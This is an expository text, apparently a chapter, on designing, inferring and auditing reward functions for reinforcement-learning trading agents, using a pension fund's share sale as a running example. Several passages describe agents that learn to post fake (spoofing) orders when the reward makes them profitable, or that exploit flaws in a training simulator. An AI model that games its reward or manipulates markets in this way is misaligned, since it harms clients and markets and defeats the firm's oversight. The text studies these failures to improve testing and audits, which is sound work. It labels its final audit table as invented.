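If a fake order would lose €500 on average, the trader with no objection to fake orders posts one only 0.7% of the time. The law-abiding trader is then only about twice as likely as the other to produce 100 clean orders in a row. If a fake order would instead earn €500, the law-abiding trader is about 150 times as likely as the other to produce even a single clean order.

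Even then, the record shows only that something outweighed a gain of about €500. A reward with a €600 penalty for fake orders would also fit the record, and an agent trained on that reward would post a fake order if it stood to gain €5,000. A firm that knows about a ban should therefore impose it as a hard constraint instead of relying on an algorithm to infer it from past trades.

### Inferring a saver's goals

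Dixon and Halperin (2020), in *G-Learner and GIRL*, apply the inverse method to retirement saving. G-Learner is an agent that manages a portfolio for a known reward, and GIRL infers the reward from a record of trades. The reward in each quarter is

R = −c − λ·E[(P − V)²] − uᵀΩu

Here c is the saver's contribution, V is the portfolio's value at the end of the quarter and P is its target. The list u contains the amounts traded in each asset, and the last term approximates trading costs. The target is

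P = (1 − ρ)B + ρηW

where B is a benchmark value, W is the portfolio's current value, η is the growth factor the saver wants and ρ sets how much that growth counts. The squared term also penalises the portfolio for beating its target, so Dixon and Halperin suggest setting the target well above the value they expect.

G-Learner chooses trades at random, with probabilities

π(u | x) ∝ π₀(u | x)·e^(βG(x, u))

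where x lists the current holdings, π₀ is a reference policy and G is the expected value of making trades u and continuing from there. G also includes a charge for straying from the reference policy later on. Because the reward is quadratic and the reference policy follows a normal distribution, the program can calculate the solution without a neural network. It takes a few seconds for 100 assets.

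GIRL starts with a guess for λ, η, ρ and Ω, then calculates G-Learner's policy for that guess and the probability of the observed trades under that policy. It then adjusts the guess to make the trades more probable. In Dixon and Halperin's test, this took about 200 rounds. The test used simulated prices for 99 shares and a safe bond over 30 quarters, and the trades came from a G-Learner with known parameters, not a real saver.

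Leukam, Koffi and Djagba (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal*, ran a similar test over 25 quarters. The table compares the true and inferred parameters for both tests. The number ω sets the size of the trading-cost term.

| Parameter | Dixon and Halperin: true | Inferred | Leukam and colleagues: true | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, weight on missing the target | 0.001 | 0.000987 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
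| η, desired growth factor | 1.01 | 1.0912 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ρ, weight on desired growth | 0.4 | 0.406 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ω, trading costs | 0.15 | 0.149 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

Dixon and Halperin describe their inferred values as close to the true ones. Three of them are close, but the inferred η implies that the saver wants growth of 9% a quarter instead of 1%. With the benchmark and portfolio both starting at $1,000, the true target for the first quarter is $1,004 and the inferred target is $1,037. Yet the two sets of parameters produced very similar returns.

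The errors in the later test were larger, with λ 40% too low, but the Sharpe ratio was almost the same with the inferred parameters (0.483) as with the true ones (0.481). Leukam and colleagues present the new values as an optimised reward. GIRL was meant to recover the original reward, so it makes more sense to call the difference an estimation error that happened not to affect performance. A firm that checked only performance would not notice that it had inferred the client's goals incorrectly.

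Both tests also favour GIRL, because the simulated saver had exactly the kind of reward that GIRL assumes. A real saver might refuse to own tobacco shares, and GIRL would have to fit that refusal with the same few parameters. The reward also leaves out what the saver can afford. In one illustration with no cap on contributions, G-Learner set contributions of about $18,000 over seven and a half years for a saver who started with $1,000. Dixon and Halperin note that designers can add a cap.

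### Learning from several experts

Some newer methods don't require the recorded traders to be close to optimal. T-REX, for example, takes trading records ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function whose totals rank them in the same order. An agent trained on that reward can in principle outperform the best record.

Halperin, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Asset Allocation Recommendations*, applied this approach to fund managers' trading histories and passed the inferred reward to a reinforcement-learning agent. They report that the agent's recommendations improved on individual managers' performance. However, they ranked the managers by performance, so the reward reflects behaviour associated with high returns. A manager who earned those returns by ignoring the mandate would rank above one who kept to it and earned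 less.

Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present BRaG, a system that uses four simple trading rules and one trained agent as experts. BRaG blends the experts' trades into an artificial record, giving more weight to experts with higher Sharpe ratios. Some blended trades are impossible with the cash available, so BRaG replaces them with the nearest possible ones. A new agent first learns to produce trades that a second network cannot distinguish from the blended record, then trains on market returns.

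In tests on four stock markets from January 2024 to September 2025, BRaG had the highest return and Sharpe ratio in every market. On the Dow Jones shares it returned 54%, compared with 36% for an agent trained with the same algorithm on market returns alone. But its largest fall from a peak was smaller than that agent's in only two of the four markets.

BRaG uses the experts mainly as a starting point, since the final objective is market return. Orra and colleagues set the risk limit, a maximum drawdown, themselves rather than inferring it from the experts. A separate program replaces trades that it predicts would bring the portfolio too close to that limit.

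### Inverse reward design

A written reward is also evidence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017 on the assumption that designers choose a reward because it works well in the environment they have in mind. If w is what the designer truly wants and w′ is the reward they wrote, the method assumes that

P(w′ | w) ∝ e^(β × the true reward that an agent trained on w′ would earn in the training environment)

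Applying Bayes' rule to this gives a probability for each possible w. If several true objectives would have led the designer to write the same reward, the agent stays uncertain between them.

Suppose the pension fund's agent trained in busy markets, where it never accounted for more than 10% of trading. Its reward does not include its share of the volume, since this made no difference in training. One day most other traders withdraw, and following the usual schedule would make the agent the main seller. The client might not mind, or might consider this as bad as losing €10,000.

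| Action | Cost under the written reward | Cost if the client minds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the schedule | €8,000 | €18,000 |
| Slow down | €12,000 | €12,000 |

An ordinary agent keeps to the schedule. An agent that uses inverse reward design slows down if it prepares for the worst case. If it considers the average instead, it slows down when the probability that the client minds is above 40%.

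In the original experiments, this kind of caution kept simulated robots away from lava that their designers had not anticipated. Those robots could take a longer route with little loss of reward, but a trading agent rarely has such a safe alternative. If the client wanted to be out of the shares before a crash but hadn't said so, slowing down is the worst choice.

The agent can also be uncertain only about things its designers measure. If nobody included the agent's share of trading volume among the possible goals, an unusual share won't make it cautious. The method can also backfire when the written reward was already wrong in training. If the agent posted fake orders in the simulator and nobody noticed, the method treats the designer's choice of reward as evidence that fake orders are acceptable.

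### Learning from comparisons

People who cannot write down their objective can often say which of two trades they prefer. The usual model assumes that a person prefers X to Y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(X) − R(Y))))

A training program adjusts the reward R, usually a neural network, until these probabilities match the person's choices. If a manager prefers X 73% of the time, R should be one point higher for X than for the alternative. The agent then trains on R. Developers have trained many chatbots this way. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter suggest that a portfolio manager could rank an agent's proposed trades in the same way, but they don't test the idea. They also describe direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly to make the preferred trades more probable, without learning a separate reward.

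The manager should compare the plans, including their risks, before the results are known. Suppose instead that the manager sees only the final costs of one order sold on schedule A and one sold on schedule B, and picks the cheaper. If costs are independent and normally distributed, A is cheaper about 56% of the time, so the agent learns to prefer A, even for a client whose risk aversion of 0.02 makes B the better choice.

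People may also disagree about which policy is best. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter describe a method that looks for the policy that would beat every other in a majority vote, but such a policy may not exist. If one trustee ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then each policy loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

The most serious objection is that nobody can read the resulting reward, as Jonathan Hall warned in his Bank of England speech. That makes it harder for a firm to explain its trades, as regulators in some regions require. The CFA Institute summary recommends keeping a permanent log of what the agent observed, did and achieved, and publishing a "policy card" that states its objective and constraints. If the reward is a neural network, the firm could state little more about the objective on that card than who ranked the trades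 and how many they ranked.

A readable reward would not fully solve this, because the policy is usually a neural network too. Knowing that the reward penalises risk does not explain why the agent sold 3,000 shares at 2:14 p.m. But a compliance officer can notice from a written formula that it omits market disruption, whereas with a learned reward the officer has to think of market disruption first and then test whether the reward accounts for it.

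Firms can also write a short formula for the objective and use comparisons only to set its parameters, such as the client's risk aversion, while keeping bans and limits separate. This approach can still miss goals that are not in the formula, but that limitation is probably worth accepting for a broker that has to explain its trades.

### Local goals in hierarchical agents

Another way to simplify the problem is to divide the mandate into smaller goals. J.P. Morgan's system gives each of its short-term policies, such as those for passive and aggressive orders, its own reward. A designer can define success more easily for one passive order than for a whole day of trading.

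Good local results may not add up to a good overall result. Suppose the passive policy's reward is its average gain per share sold. It waits for attractive prices and sells 60,000 of the pension fund's shares for one cent more than the midpoint. The aggressive policy then has to sell the other 40,000 just before the close, at six cents below the midpoint. Together they cost the fund €1,800. Selling everything at one cent below the midpoint would have cost only €1,000, but the passive policy would have scored worse.

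For every share the passive policy leaves unsold, the designers could charge it the longer-term policy's estimate of the cost of selling that share later. That would fix this example if the estimate is accurate. Bacoyannis and colleagues list how to combine local and overall rewards rigorously as an open question. They also had some success improving execution by searching for agent settings that gave the best result over a whole order, which did not require them to design local rewards.

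Prohibitions need checking at the top level too. One policy might post a large buy order while another sells, and each action could look legitimate on its own. Only a check on the combined orders would show that they resemble spoofing.

### From written mandates to rewards

Since a mandate usually begins as text, a firm might ask a language model to turn it into a reward and a set of limits. Some evidence from robotics suggests that language models can write useful rewards. *Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs for 29 simulated tasks, and the resulting robots outperformed those trained with expert-written rewards on 83% of them. But Eureka selected and improved its rewards using a separate measure of success for each task. To use the same method, a firm would need a reliable measure of success for its whole mandate, and defining that measure is most of the work of specifying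 the objective.

The evidence from finance is less direct. *Trade-R1* made a language model's score for sound reasoning part of the reward, but people had decided that reasoning mattered and how much weight to give it. Yıldız and colleagues tested a six-rule mandate that was already in numerical form. Neither study tested whether a model can translate a client's wishes correctly.

Studies of trading systems built on language models mostly don't answer this question either, and many have other weaknesses. Of the 80 systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues, only 50 were reported to have kept training and test data in the right time order, and only 48 had controls for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist. A high return in a test without these safeguards would be weak evidence of the system's skill and no evidence of whether it followed a mandate.

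Ambiguous wording is likely to be a bigger problem than faulty code. For example, given the instruction "sell 100,000 shares by the close without disturbing the market", a model could translate "without disturbing the market" as a cap of 10% of the day's trading volume or as a penalty for market impact. On a normal day, when 2 million shares trade, the cap allows the whole order, and the agent may behave the same way under either rule. On a day when only 400,000 shares trade, an agent under the cap can sell only 40,000 and misses the deadline, while an agent under the penalty can finish the order at a worse price. The client's preference between these outcomes isn't clear from the instruction. The model could be more useful if it listed the possible readings, with an example of a day on which they differ, and let the client choose.

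## Checking that the learned strategy fits the mandate

The usual way to judge a trading strategy is a backtest, which runs it on historical data and measures what it would have earned. But an agent can make money in a backtest without following its mandate.

Schedule A for the pension fund's sale is cheaper on average than schedule B but riskier, and a client with a risk aversion of 0.02 is better off with B. If the broker backtests an agent that learned A and another that learned B on several hundred past orders, the agent that learned A will almost certainly have the lower average cost. A broker who chooses between them by average cost will therefore almost certainly pick the wrong agent for this client.

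A profitable agent may also have learned its task badly. Halperin and colleagues describe a Q-learning agent that trained for ten million steps on a simulated asset whose price tended to return to a fixed level. The agent made a good profit over 5,000 new periods, but its estimated action values were full of errors. If buying 100 shares is best at one price, buying at least 100 should be best at any lower price, but at high prices the agent's preferred trade jumped back and forth as the price changed. At very low prices, which rarely came up in training, its estimates were almost useless.

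Published backtests are often hard to interpret. Only 47 of the 80 systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues had a description of how orders turn into trades.

### Three separate questions

A firm that wants to know whether an agent fits its mandate has to ask three things:

- Does the reward express the mandate?
- Did the agent learn the reward?
- Were the market estimates right?

Kolm and Ritter (2025) set out a similar sequence in *Reinforcement Learning for Asset and Portfolio Management*, an educational overview for practitioners. According to Tavakoli and colleagues, Kolm and Ritter distinguish reward specification, learning and decision quality, and put the step of writing a reward that matches the mandate ahead of training. They also discuss validating agents against policies already known to be best.

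A firm can check a reward before training an agent. For example, a broker can show the client a few sample schedules with their costs and risks, and see whether the reward ranks them as the client does. If the client prefers schedule B but the reward ranks schedule A higher, training will steer the agent toward A.

| Question | A failure in the pension fund's sale | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
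| Does the reward express the mandate? | The reward stops at the close, so the agent ignores the price slump it leaves behind | The client's ranking of sample schedules |
| Did the agent learn the reward? | The agent sells at a steady pace, although a faster start would earn more reward | A known best policy, or a limit on how much reward the agent is missing |
| Were the market estimates right? | The simulator fills passive orders too easily | Real fills and price moves, compared with simulated ones |

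Of the four faults described earlier, an omitted goal and a wrong weight concern the reward, while a simulator flaw is an error in the market estimates.

### A certificate for reward alignment

Tavakoli and colleagues developed an audit for the mandate to maximise the mean of final wealth minus φ times its variance. Their target is the equilibrium policy, in which each decision is the best one given the decisions that follow. They measure how far an agent falls short of it by the *deviation gain*, the most that the mean-variance score could rise if the agent changed one decision and kept the rest of its policy.

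Their test market shows how a plausible reward can miss this target. It has one share and two regimes, good and bad. In the good regime, the share gains 9% on average if the market stays good and loses 5% if it turns bad. A gain today therefore tends to come with good prospects tomorrow, which makes the final result riskier than the separate steps suggest. Suppose each regime has an 80% chance of continuing, φ is 1 and there is no interest. With two decisions left in the good regime, the best policy holds 1.63 units of the share. A policy that considers each step on its own holds 1.77. For a single share without interest, the deviation gain is

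φσ²(u − u*)²

where u is the agent's position, u* is the best position and σ² is the variance of the return. Here σ² is 0.0175, so the gain is about 0.00033.

In most problems nobody knows u*. The audit gets around this by using the agent's critic, the network that estimates future gains. In the same simple case, the bound is

√(deviation gain) ≤ |g| / (2σ√φ) + (√φ / 2)·S

- **g** is the rate at which the score would rise if the agent held slightly more of the share, calculated with the critic's estimates.
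- **S** is an upper limit on the gap between the critic's highest and lowest error across market states.

The term with g measures how much the agent could still improve if its critic were right. The term with S allows for improvements that the critic's errors might hide. Only differences between those errors matter, because a critic that overestimates every state by 10 still ranks the actions correctly.

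The auditor calculates S backwards from the last decision. At each step, the critic's estimate should equal the expected gain from that step plus its expected estimate at the next one. The auditor measures how much the difference between the two varies across states, then adds ρ times the next step's S. The factor ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the current state affects the next one. In the example it is 0.6, so errors about later steps add less to S the further ahead they are.

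A constructed example shows why the bound needs S. The critic's errors made g zero everywhere, so the agent appeared to have finished learning, but its true deviation gain was 0.103. The bound was 0.897, which is far too high but is at least a sign that something may be wrong.

The audit can also distinguish a wrong reward from poor learning. The auditor splits g into the slope of the training reward and the difference between that slope and the mandate's. A large reward slope means the agent has more to learn, and a large difference means the reward is wrong.

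### What the controlled tests found

Tavakoli and colleagues compared a "step-by-step" reward, which ignored the link between today's return and later gains, with a corrected reward that included it. They tested both in nine versions of this market, combining 4, 12 or 24 decisions with three probabilities that a regime would continue, and repeated the training with twenty random seeds. The agents trained on each reward used the same data and started from the same parameters.

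| Training method and reward | Distance from the best policy | Largest deviation gain | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training, step-by-step | 0.610 | 0.0032 | 0.0064 |
| Direct training, corrected | 0.249 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| PPO, step-by-step | 1.728 | 0.0235 | 0.0328 |
| PPO, corrected | 1.153 | 0.0118 | 0.0172 |

With direct training, the corrected reward cut the distance by 59.2% and the deviation gain by 81.4%. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, it cut them by 33.3% and 49.8%, and a good deal of learning error remained. The PPO tests covered only two markets and ten seeds and used a different amount of computation, so they do not show which training method is better.

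A simpler test without neural networks separated the two kinds of error more clearly. Increasing the data from 128 to 8,192 samples for each date and regime reduced the distance from 1.44 to 0.16 with the corrected reward, but only from 1.50 to 0.59 with the step-by-step reward, because more data cannot make up for what that reward leaves out.

### An audit that reaches no decision

The bounds in the table require exact knowledge of the market. For a more realistic audit, Tavakoli and colleagues estimated the bound from fresh observations, with 95% confidence that it holds at every date and in every regime.

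In one worked example, the mandate allows a deviation gain of up to 0.001. The auditor draws 32,768 observations for each of 12 dates in each of two regimes, or 786,432 in total, and obtains an upper bound of 0.004992 on the gain. The auditor cannot approve the agent because the bound exceeds the tolerance, and cannot reject it because a high upper bound does not prove that the true gain is too large. The true gain in the simulator is 0.000506, which is within the tolerance, but the auditor cannot observe it.

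The same agent would pass with a tolerance of 0.01, so the firm has to fix the tolerance before it sees the result. It must also choose the statistical method in advance. A cruder method gave a bound of 0.041214, and the researchers introduced the tighter method after seeing such results.

More data would help, but perhaps not enough. Even with exact knowledge of the market, the bound averaged 0.001257 across the twenty audited policies, which is above 0.001. The amount of data is already unrealistic, since collecting 786,432 daily returns would take about 3,100 years.

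### Better alignment without better returns

Tavakoli and colleagues also tested rewards without a learning agent, using monthly returns of American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2025. Each month, an optimiser chose a portfolio without short positions, based on estimates from the previous 120 months. The mandate was a mean-variance score for one month, minus trading costs. The researchers tested 21 cases, combining seven methods of estimating covariance with groups of 10, 30 and 49 industries.

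The joint correction described earlier, which rescales both the penalty on squared gains and the trading costs, brought the portfolio almost exactly to the target in every case. Even a version that started from the expected return of the current holdings removed about 98% of the error. But a simpler formula, correctly derived for an investor without constraints, moved the constrained portfolio further from the target in all 14 cases with 30 or 49 industries.

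Here are some results for ten industries. The target is the best portfolio under the mandate *if the estimates are right*.

| Portfolio | Distance from the target | Sharpe ratio | Realised mean-variance score, basis points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | 0.000 | 0.570 | −8.5 |
| Penalty on squared gains, uncorrected | 0.008 | 0.573 | −7.2 |
| Minimum variance | 0.238 | 0.645 | 5.3 |
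| Equal weights | 0.435 | 0.622 | −11.9 |

The corrected reward expressed the mandate better, but its realised score was slightly worse, probably because the estimated returns were poor. Penalising squared gains makes the portfolio depend less on those estimates, so this error in the original reward seems to have offset part of the error in them. The minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores the estimates altogether, had the best realised score among the portfolios based on means and variances in all 21 cases.

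A firm that chose its reward by backtest would have kept the uncorrected reward and never examined the covariance estimates, which can matter much more. In one case with 49 industries, a different covariance estimate moved the target by 0.094, while the uncorrected reward moved the portfolio by only 0.022. Even 36 years of data were not enough to determine which covariance method was best, since the confidence intervals for all 18 comparisons of realised score included zero.

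### Where the certificate does not apply

The proof behind the certificate assumes that the agent's trades do not affect the market and that its policy does not depend on its wealth. It also assumes that the market has a limited number of states, all visible to the agent. The audit from observations requires returns to stay within known limits, and the auditor must be able to draw independent observations at every date and in every state. Historical prices do not provide such observations because they come in a single sequence in which one day influences the next.

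Several of these assumptions don't hold for the pension fund's agent. Its sales push the price down, and its state must include the number of unsold shares, which depends on its earlier actions. The bound also covers changing only one decision at a time, so changing several together might bring a larger improvement.

Tavakoli and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe a realistic test with many assets and decisions as an open problem. For now, a firm could use the certificate to compare training methods in a simplified market, but not to approve an agent for live trading. The audit also takes the mandate as given, so an agent that passed could still be unfit for a client who cares about secrecy, which the mean-variance score does not include.

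### A correct reward that the agent could not learn

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested an agent in a game with a known mathematical solution. A broker takes orders from a trader who has private information about future prices, and from uninformed clients whose orders arrive at random. The broker trades in the public market to manage the resulting inventory. It aims to maximise final cash plus the value of its inventory, minus a penalty for inventory left at the end. The solution gives the best trading speed in every situation.

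The researchers replaced the broker with a PPO agent that made 5,000 decisions per game and could choose speeds between −100 and 100. They derived its reward from the broker's goal and confirmed numerically that the rewards added up correctly. The reward left out only the unpredictable part of price changes, which averages zero. They checked that dividing continuous trading into steps barely changed the best actions.

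| Broker | Average payoff | Typical error in trading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Known solution | 0.13 | 0 |
| PPO, ordinary network | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| PPO, network with memory | −39.19 | 31.3 |

The known solution scored far higher on the agent's own reward, so this was a learning error. Without the random client orders, the ordinary network's error was much lower, at 5.5.

To find the cause, Wong and Campajola then gave a network of the same design the right actions as examples. It imitated the solution with an error of only 2.3, so the design was probably adequate. But they ran this test without the random client orders, so it doesn't quite cover the case in which PPO failed.

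The critic was a more likely cause. It explained about 93% of the variation in future rewards, so it could tell good situations from bad ones. But it couldn't reliably tell which action was better, which an agent needs in order to improve. When two trading speeds 20 units apart were compared in 120 situations, the critic picked the better one only 51.7% of the time.

Changes to the reward that should have been harmless or helpful did not clearly improve the agent's performance. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it lowered the average payoff from −5.75 to −34.99. The researchers also added potential-based shaping derived from the exact solution, so that the expected reward at each step depended only on how far the action was from the best one. The average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so the improvement may have been due to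 chance.

Missing information did not explain the failure either. In another test, the researchers hid the informed trader's inventory and private signal. A controller that estimated them from past orders still earned 0.1297, while the PPO agents earned less than −21.

Wong and Campajola kept the known solution for one level of trading costs unchanged, halved the actual costs and trained PPO to add a correction to it. All five training runs improved the payoff, but on average they closed only 2.22% of the gap to the best policy for the new costs. Recalculating the solution would have gained about 45 times as much, but it requires knowing the new costs. When costs stayed the same or rose, PPO did not reliably improve the payoff.

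These results come from one algorithm, and each agent trained for only 800 complete games, or four million decisions. A different method or longer training might succeed. But a firm with no known solution to compare against would have seen only a payoff of −7, and might have blamed the reward or the market.

### Practical checks and what they miss

When a firm's real problem has no known solution, staff can test the agent in a simplified market that has one, such as the standard execution model, and compare its actions with the best schedule. For example, Halperin and colleagues trained an agent to hedge an option without giving it the pricing formula or the volatility, and found that its positions closely followed the textbook hedge. Where there is no known solution to compare against, staff can at least check the direction of the agent's responses, such as whether it sells faster when the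 client is more risk-averse. An agent that passes these tests can still fail when it faces complications that the simplified market leaves out.

Stress scenarios cover some of those complications. The broker can halve the market's volume, widen the spread or replay a past crisis. But there have been few independent crises, and people tend to invent variations on the ones they remember. The broker should also vary each scenario in small steps, since a neural network may not respond smoothly.

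An agent may seem to conceal its order only because it exploits flaws in the responsive simulator that trained it. The broker should therefore test it in a second responsive simulator, which has different traders and was not used in training. If both simulators share a mistaken assumption about real traders, neither will expose it.

A test for forbidden conduct has to include situations in which that conduct would be profitable. The broker can create situations that reward a fake buy order and count how often the agent posts one. Any program that blocks such orders should be switched off during the test, so that the results show which orders the policy produces on its own. Yıldız and colleagues likewise ran each policy without correcting its actions and counted the days on which it breached their mandate.

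An agent that passes every test may still manipulate the market. If it posts no fake orders in 3,000 independent tests, the broker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that met 200 such situations a day would post a fake order about every five days. The test also detects only the kinds of manipulation that its designers thought of. The broker can look for other kinds by inferring a reward from the agent's orders. Halperin and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Yang, Qiao and colleagues that used inferred rewards to group high-frequency trading strategies, partly to help detect manipulation.

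Small live trials test the market estimates directly. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026), which presents a portfolio agent for individual investors, outlines a trial with 10 to 50 users and modest sums of real money. The developers would record how often users override the agent, how often its risk reviewer flags or blocks a trade, and whether users agree with the reviewer. The agent has had no real users yet. Small trials are limited for execution agents, because selling 1,000 shares does not show how the market would react to a sale of 100,000.

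After deployment, the market can change even if the agent does not. The broker will usually notice this sooner in the agent's individual orders than in its overall costs. Suppose 60% of its passive orders normally fill. A fall to 45% is clear after about 100 child orders, which may take less than a day. If average costs rise by 3 basis points and have a standard deviation of 20, equally clear evidence takes about 400 parent orders. This monitoring misses anything the broker does not measure, and it can miss a slow change if staff keep updating their idea of what is normal.

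### An audit of the pension fund's agent

Suppose the broker audits the agent that sells the fund's 100,000 shares. In the standard execution model, the client's risk aversion corresponds to a kT of 2. The results below are invented.

| Part of the mandate | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good price | 2,000 orders in a simulator kept out of training | 0.5 basis points cheaper than the standard schedule | Pass in simulation |
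| Client's risk appetite | A simple market with a known best schedule | 39,700 shares unsold after three hours, instead of 32,400 | Fail |
| Finish by the close; never sell below €49.50 | The price falls to €49.00 at noon and stays there | The agent stops selling and misses the deadline | Instruction unclear |
| No purchases; no more than 100,000 shares sold | 10,000 forbidden orders sent straight to the outside control | All blocked | Pass |
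| Secrecy | A program guesses from public data whether a large seller is active | Right 56% of the time, against 50% by chance | Undecided |
| No market disturbance | The same simulated days with and without the order | The price is 8 cents lower the next morning, against 3 cents with the standard schedule | Fail |
| No manipulation | 3,000 tempting situations with the control off | 45 fake buy orders | Pass only with the control on |

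To explain the failed risk test, the broker scores the correct schedule with the agent's reward. The agent's schedule scores higher, so the agent learned its reward and the fault is in the reward. The number of unsold shares, 39,700, matches what the execution model gives for half the client's risk aversion. Staff discover that someone entered the client's weight on variance into a formula that divides it by two. This error may also explain the good price, because an agent that sells too slowly should have lower trading costs on average.

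The agent failed the disturbance check for another reason. Its reward ends at the close, so no change to the reward's existing weights would make it account for the next morning's prices. The broker can add a penalty for the later price slump or cap sales in the last half hour.

The agent cannot meet both the deadline and the minimum price if the price stays at €49.00. More testing won't resolve this conflict, so the broker has to ask the fund which matters more. Testing also can't settle whether the agent keeps its selling secret, because real traders may be better at spotting a large seller than the broker's program is.

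The outside control would stop all 45 fake orders, but the attempts show the reward still makes manipulation profitable. The broker should remove buy orders from the available actions during training as well, so the agent does not learn a strategy that relies on them.

Each of these changes requires retraining, so the broker has to repeat the whole audit, including the tests the agent previously passed, before trying the retrained agent on small live orders with a trader ready to take over.
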